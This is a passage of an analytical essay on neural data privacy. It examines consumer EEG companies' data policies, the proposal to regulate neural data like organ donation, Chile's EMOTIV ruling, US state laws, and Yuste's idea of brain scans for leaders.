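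Yuste's other summaries vary in accuracy. In *Mental privacy*, he and Szoszkiewicz correctly write that 29 companies have unrestricted access to the data, but also that all the companies "take possession" of it. In his August 2025 column, he wrote that most companies allow the data to be sold, which is true only if policies that don't mention sale are counted as allowing it. A 2024 newsletter from the Neurorights Foundation reported that 20 companies could "share or sell" neural data, although that count covers only sharing. The summary by Pauzauskie and colleagues, which Yuste co-wrote two weeks before the Senate hearing, is accurate.

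Sharing can also be fairly ordinary, since the most common recipients are service providers, such as firms that manage databases. Storing recordings on another company's servers counts as sharing, but it is very different from selling them to an advertiser.

The study's best evidence shows how little customers can find out. Only 13 of the 30 companies mention neural data in their policies, and eight have policies that cover only their websites. Companies also disagree about whether neural data is personal. Healium treats EEG as information that can identify someone, while EMOTIV says EEG on its own cannot. The difference matters because OpenBCI, for example, reserves the right to disclose non-identifying information "without restriction". If a company treats EEG as non-identifying, its promises about personal data may not cover the recordings.

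Genser and colleagues examined only documents, so they can't show what companies do with recordings. Their sample is also a small part of a growing market. The Centre for Future Generations counted 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, up from 41 ten years earlier.

### Advertisers, employers, insurers and blackmailers

In his 2025 column, Yuste lists what others could do with the data, though he gives no actual cases. Companies could use people's moods or inner monologue to target advertisements. Employers could use the data in hiring, and insurers could raise premiums or refuse care. Criminals or foreign powers could use it for blackmail.

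One case in the foundation's study comes from China, where an investor in BrainCo gave 50 headbands to a primary school, which reportedly used them to monitor pupils' concentration. The data went to the teacher and the company's server, but not to the parents. The school suspended the programme after a Wall Street Journal video about it attracted more than a million views. BrainCo said the product was for training concentration and was not a monitoring system.

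Employers already use SmartCap's headpiece to monitor workers' brains, though for safety. Genser and colleagues worry that employers could use such devices to discipline or fire people, but report no case of it. In marketing, L'Oréal and EMOTIV announced a partnership in 2022 to use EEG in shops to help customers choose a perfume. These customers knew they were wearing a headset, so this is very different from secretly targeting people by mood.

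Police could also get the data, since 17 of the 30 companies say they may hand it over in response to legal requests. The study illustrates what could follow with a case from genetic testing, in which detectives caught a murderer by comparing DNA from a crime scene with genetic data.

Today's headsets can't reveal anyone's inner monologue to an advertiser, though detecting mood is more plausible. Inaccurate readings could also do harm, since a pupil can get into trouble over a concentration score just as easily when it is wrong.

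### Why old recordings could become more revealing

A headset records the whole signal that reaches its electrodes, not just the part its app uses. Genser and colleagues estimate, without giving a source, that a typical product needs only about a hundredth of the compressed recording it sends to the company's servers. Somebody could later run different software on the rest. In their example, a company could search a recording made to measure attention for signs of brain disease.

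The people who made the recording don't need to have labelled it for this purpose. Suppose a customer meditates with a headset for three years and then starts using it to control a computer. The computer's log would show what the customer was trying to do at each moment. A company could use that log to train a decoder, then try the decoder on the old meditation recordings. Changes in the headset or its position would make this harder.

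Data from other people could help too. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) cites a model called REVE. Its developers trained it on recordings from 25,000 people and designed it to adapt to different electrode arrangements. Such a model could find patterns in a customer's old recording that nobody knew to look for when the customer agreed to the terms.

Removing names offers some protection, but it may not last. Genser and colleagues call it "indisputable" that consumer neural data will soon identify people, though they write that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet done this with current EEG systems. Deletion would be safer, but many companies that offer it keep a de-identified copy. Muse may keep using de-identified data after a customer closes an account, and IDUN Technologies, which says it stores only anonymised data, intends to keep it "for a long time".

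## The proposal to treat neural data like organs

One of Yuste's proposals, set out with colleagues in a 2017 *Nature* article, is to protect neural data with rules borrowed from organ donation. Nobody could share a person's neural data unless that person explicitly opted in, through a procedure that specified who would use the data, for what and for how long. Governments would also strictly regulate the sale, commercial transfer and use of neural data, on the model of the National Organ Transplant Act, the 1984 US law that bans the sale of human organs.

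The first part responds to people's habit of giving up their privacy to internet companies without understanding what they are losing. The second responds to the risk that data from willing sharers will expose people who refuse, which consent can't prevent. Suppose a million people sell their headset recordings along with their search histories. A company could train a model to link patterns in the searches to signs of mood or attention in the recordings, then apply it to the searches of someone who has never worn a headset. Yuste and colleagues thought such conclusions could be "good enough" to be a threat.

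This differs from the usual reason for banning organ sales, which is to protect poor people from risking their health for money. Selling a kidney reveals nothing about other people. A ban on sales would also solve only part of the problem, since a company could train the same model on donated recordings, so the proposal to regulate *use* matters more here. Yuste and colleagues also suggested federated learning, which trains a model on each user's device so that the raw data never leaves it. That protects the people who share their data, but the company could still apply the finished model to everyone else.

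A later version of the proposal was stricter. According to Wajnerman Paz's *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?*, people could donate brain data only for altruistic purposes, and trading it would be illegal even with their consent.

### A discount for recordings

Suppose a company sells a meditation headset for $300 and offers $100 off to customers who let it sell their recordings to an advertising firm. A customer called Ana is interested.

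| Situation | Ordinary consent | Organ-like rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana accepts the standard terms without reading them | The company can share her recordings if the terms allow it | The company can't share anything |
| Ana reads the offer and accepts it | The sale is legal and she saves $100 | The sale is illegal, whatever she signed |
| Ana gives her recordings to a university for nothing | Legal | Legal if she opts in to that use |
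| Ana's brother refuses to share | A model trained on other people's recordings may still reveal something about him | The same risk, but probably with fewer recordings to train on |

Treating neural data like organs would deny Ana $100 that she may reasonably want. The best argument for doing so is that her brother bears some of the harm from her decision and had no say in it.

The company could also try to get round the ban by selling the headset for $200 and charging another $100 for a version that keeps recordings private. Regulators would then have to decide whether charging for privacy amounts to paying for data. The later version of the proposal, which would ban all commercial use, could even stop the company from using Ana's recordings to run the meditation app she paid for.

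### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a kidney donor, someone who gives away a recording of their brain activity loses nothing physical. López-Silva, Wajnerman-Paz and Molnar-Gabor (2024), in *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy*, compare EEG with a biopsy, in which a doctor has to remove tissue to get the information. EEG electrodes only copy a signal, and the original stays in the brain.

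People who sell their neural data don't risk surgery, which weakens the case for banning sales. But a bad sale is harder to undo because, unlike a kidney, a recording can be copied. A company can sell it to a hundred buyers, and deleting one copy leaves the others.

The comparison also fits the opt-in rule less well than Yuste and colleagues suggested when they wrote that most countries treat organs and tissues this way. Many countries, including Spain and Chile, presume that adults are willing to donate after death unless they have objected. Applying that rule to neural data would give companies everyone's recordings by default. Living donors are a better comparison because even those countries require them to agree explicitly.

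A ban on sales could also hinder research. Many laboratories pay volunteers for their time, and companies may be unwilling to collect large datasets if they can't charge for access. Lawmakers could write exceptions, as organ laws do for donors' expenses, but they would have to decide when paying people for their time becomes paying for their data.

In *Is Your Neural Data Part of Your Mind?* (2022), Abel Wajnerman Paz, a philosopher at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, looked for a better basis for protecting neural data. He objected that the Morningside Group had never explained why neural data should be treated as an organ. Organs are made of organic material and neural data is not, so he doubted that the right to bodily integrity could cover it.

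He compares neural data to a property of the brain rather than a piece of it. Some information is "medium independent", as a melody is the same on a record or a phone. He argues that neural data is medium-independent information about a particular brain, and that it belongs to a domain unique to how that brain is organised. On this view, a recording on a company's server could give access to part of someone's mind even though no part of their brain has been removed.

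This argument explains better than the organ comparison why a copy could matter so much. But it supports much stronger protection for an implant's detailed recordings than for a headband's drowsiness signal. It also doesn't show that selling the data is wrong, since people sell memoirs, which can be more revealing than any EEG.

Two years later, Wajnerman Paz, López-Silva and Molnar-Gabor accepted that neural data may be closer to who we are than other data is, but concluded that this "cannot ground the organic analogy". They suggested it might be better to treat neural data as a special kind of sensitive data, like genetic data, with stronger safeguards. Genetic data seems a closer match than organs because it is easy to copy, and because people who share theirs expose relatives who never agreed to it, which is the problem that led Yuste and colleagues to propose limits on sales of neural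 data.

### Chile's law and the case against EMOTIV

Chilean senators adopted the organ comparison in a neuroprotection bill from October 2020. Article 7 of the first version would have required the collection, storage and sharing of neural data to comply with the country's organ donation law "as applicable". Under that wording, courts would have had to work out which transplant rules made sense for neural data.

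The senators later dropped the clause. According to López-Silva and colleagues, the new Article 11 requires informed consent for specific purposes and treats neural data as sensitive data under Chile's ordinary privacy law. The bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies when their article appeared in May 2024. That December, Yuste told Spanish senators that no country yet had a neuroprotection law, according to the Senado transcript.

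A Brazilian bill from 2021 would also restrict trade in neural data, but by amending the country's general data protection law. It would forbid companies to share neural data with each other for economic advantage. A legislature can therefore ban this trade without deciding that neural data resembles an organ.

Chile changed its constitution in 2021, after Yuste presented the idea to its senators. The amendment protects brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, the amendment helped Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator who had campaigned for neurorights, win a case against the headset company EMOTIV. Yuste described Girardi to the Spanish senators only as a Chilean citizen.

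José M. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, describes the dispute in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). Girardi had bought an EMOTIV EEG headset and chosen the free licence. Only customers with a paid "Pro" licence could access their own recordings, so the data ownership promised in EMOTIV's privacy policy was of little use to him. The company kept all customers' recordings in its cloud, even after they deleted their accounts, and its terms let it share the data for purposes that Girardi had never specifically approved.

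The Supreme Court ruled for Girardi in August 2023. Yuste says the court ordered EMOTIV to delete Girardi's data and submit to an inspection by the health authorities. According to *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, the judges said the state should anticipate the effects of new technologies as well as protect "human integrity in its totality". This supports Yuste's view that legal protection should come early.

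But Girardi's complaints were about access, deletion and consent, which ordinary data protection laws also cover. He didn't need to show that anyone had decoded his thoughts, and the court didn't need an organ law or the neuroprotection bill. The constitutional amendment strengthened his complaints in a country whose privacy law was fairly weak, but the case does little to show whether neural data needs its own rules.

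### US states chose a quicker route

In the United States, Yuste's foundation has backed state laws that define neural data and extend to it the existing protections for sensitive personal data. Colorado and California passed theirs in 2024. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that Montana had followed by mid-2025 and that at least six other states were discussing similar bills.

The proposal is attractive because it could be enacted quickly. Yuste told the Spanish senators that he had worked with the country's data protection agency on extending the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to brain data. People told him this was impossible, because every EU country would have to agree and it could take another fifteen years. His father, a parliamentary lawyer, had called a Spanish constitutional amendment "madness". Adding a definition to an existing law is much easier, and Yuste suggested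 that Spain do the same.

The drawback is that the weaknesses of the existing law also apply to neural data. California's privacy law lets consumers tell companies to limit their use of sensitive data, which is an opt-out rather than the opt-in that Yuste and colleagues wanted. Colorado's 2024 law covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. A company that uses a recording to infer a customer's mood could argue that the law doesn't apply. Neither state bans the sale of neural data, which the organ proposal would do.

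Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that protecting neural data is not enough to protect the privacy of the mind. He observes that most of the state laws simply add neural data to a list of sensitive data. Companies can also learn about people's minds from what they type, buy and watch, which supports his argument.

Federal law fills few of the gaps because the United States has no comprehensive privacy law. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, however, that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive handling of neural data. Yuste said his foundation had added a clause on neural data to a proposed federal privacy law.

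### The medical model

Yuste told the senators that, as a doctor, he found another option, the medical model, "very logical". Under this model, every device that records or changes brain activity would count as a medical device, and all neural data would count as medical data. In his words, "we take it away from the technology companies". He said Chile's neuroprotection bill would apply the model to devices by requiring the country's public health institute to inspect and approve them. He likes the model because most countries already have medical laws that protect patients' dignity and privacy.

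It would do some good even if headsets never read thoughts. A regulator could ask a company to prove that its headband improves concentration, and could stop it from selling a stress detector that doesn't work. But companies would have to pay for that evidence before selling anything, so they have a reason to resist. A $200 meditation headband might disappear from the market or become much more expensive.

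The model may also protect privacy less than Yuste expects. Device regulators mainly check whether a product is safe and does what its maker says. In the United States, the main health privacy law applies mostly to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, so calling a headband a medical device wouldn't automatically bring its maker under it. Yuste also said that the European Medicines Agency would approve the devices, but in the EU separate organisations called notified bodies mostly do that.

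The medical model is also in some tension with his other advice, because it would require regulators to keep up with every new device. When Senator Javier Márquez asked whether it was better to regulate technologies or to create rights, Yuste replied that technologies are hard to regulate because they keep changing course, which was why the Morningside Group had chosen rights.

In their 2025 article in *EMBO Reports*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste list the medical model as one of several options. They call a ban on all sharing or trade of neural data "hard-line". A "more balanced alternative" is data solidarity, which would treat neural data as a shared resource for the public good. Contributors would share in the benefits, and governments would support valuable research. This would suit scientists much better than a strict ban on sales, but someone would have to decide which research is valuable.

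They also want users to have continuing control. Someone who agrees to a recording during morning meditation may not realise that the headset can still log signs of anxiety later in the day. For uncertain risks, they suggest checking devices already on sale, requiring companies to assess the effects on human rights, and possibly pausing the most controversial products. Governments could adopt most of these measures without deciding whether neural data is like an organ, a medical record or something else.

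### Regulating uses instead

Muñoz helped Girardi win, but he thinks lawmakers are drawing the wrong lesson. He argues that laws should regulate neural data according to how people use it, which would protect both researchers and the people they study "without freezing science". US states define neural data differently, so a laboratory that shares recordings across state lines may face several sets of rules for the same file.

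A rule about how data is used can also cover data other than neural data. If an employer rejects someone because of early signs of Parkinson's disease, it makes little difference to that person whether the signs came from an EEG recording or from the way they typed. A law that protects only neural data would miss the second case, which Yuste and colleagues described in 2017.

Some recent laws already work this way. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The exception could cover the headpieces that detect drowsy drivers, but it is less clear whether the ban would cover a headband that scores pupils' concentration. In August, Johnson's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported that companies, unions and lawmakers in California were competing to shape rules on brain sensors. By November,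 Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) was advising clients that the state had broken new ground in regulating the collection of neural data in AI workplace surveillance.

López-Silva and colleagues give one reason to keep special rules for neural data. An employee who dislikes a colleague can hide the dislike by behaving politely, but might be unable to hide it from a device that measures brain activity directly. Another reason is that old recordings may become more revealing, and copies may have spread widely by the time anyone discovers a harmful use. Limits on collection and storage would help with that, while a ban on particular uses would depend on catching the people who break it.

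The Spanish legal philosopher Pablo de Lora (2026), in *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, raises the more basic question of whether anyone can trace neural data to an individual as they can with DNA. The answer depends on the device. Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* warns that matching anonymous brain data with photographs on social media can identify people. That is plausible for an MRI scan of the whole head, which can include the shape of the face, but an EEG headband doesn't record facial shape. De Lora's doubt is reasonable for today's headsets, though a recording stored under a customer's name identifies them without any decoding.

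International bodies have mostly avoided the organ comparison. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology emphasises informed consent. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) points out that the recommendation contains no enforceable prohibitions, and that consent may offer little protection when an employer asks for it. The UN's special rapporteur on privacy has urged countries to pass specific rules for neural data. A UN advisory committee preferred to develop official interpretations of existing treaties, which people could cite in court.

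In October 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a paper on governing neural data. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the paper makes recommendations for using the data securely in both research and commerce, so the OECD evidently expects a market for it.

Europe has generally tried to adapt existing laws, according to the Spanish government's futuros.gob.es, although the region of Cantabria proposed explicit protection for neural data in 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's independent ethics advisers recommended an "infrastructure approach" in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste concede that the GDPR already protects neural data better than the laws of many other places, though it never mentions neurotechnology and lawyers disagree about how far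 it applies.

### Scanning future leaders

At the Senate hearing, Márquez also asked whether consent was enough to protect workers, who may be afraid to refuse a brain device offered by their employer. Yuste said he completely agreed about consent. In the same answer, he suggested that anyone about to lead a country should have their brain scanned.

The scan would examine brain areas linked to aggression, such as the amygdala. Yuste said a person with a very high reading "might not pass the test". He compared this to putting up traffic lights to protect the public. He said he was speaking with the naivety of a scientist and knew nothing about politics, so this was not a worked-out proposal.

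No such test exists. The amygdala also responds to fear and to many other things that matter to a person, so high activity doesn't show that someone is dangerous. To train a decoder for this, researchers would need scans of many leaders, some of whom later started wars and some of whom didn't.

Even a surprisingly good test would mostly reject harmless people. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidates would start an unjustified war, and that the test catches 9 of them while wrongly failing 10% of the others. It would fail 108 people, 99 of whom would have been harmless.

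The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the right to mental privacy, which Yuste had described earlier in the hearing. A candidate could agree to the scan, but refusing would mean giving up the job, the pressure that worried Márquez. Yuste could argue that leaders are a special case because they can send people to war, but airlines could make a similar argument about pilots, and police forces about armed officers.

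The answer is clearer under his own comparison with organs. A country can ask candidates for office to publish their tax returns, but it can't make them donate a kidney, no matter how many lives that might save.
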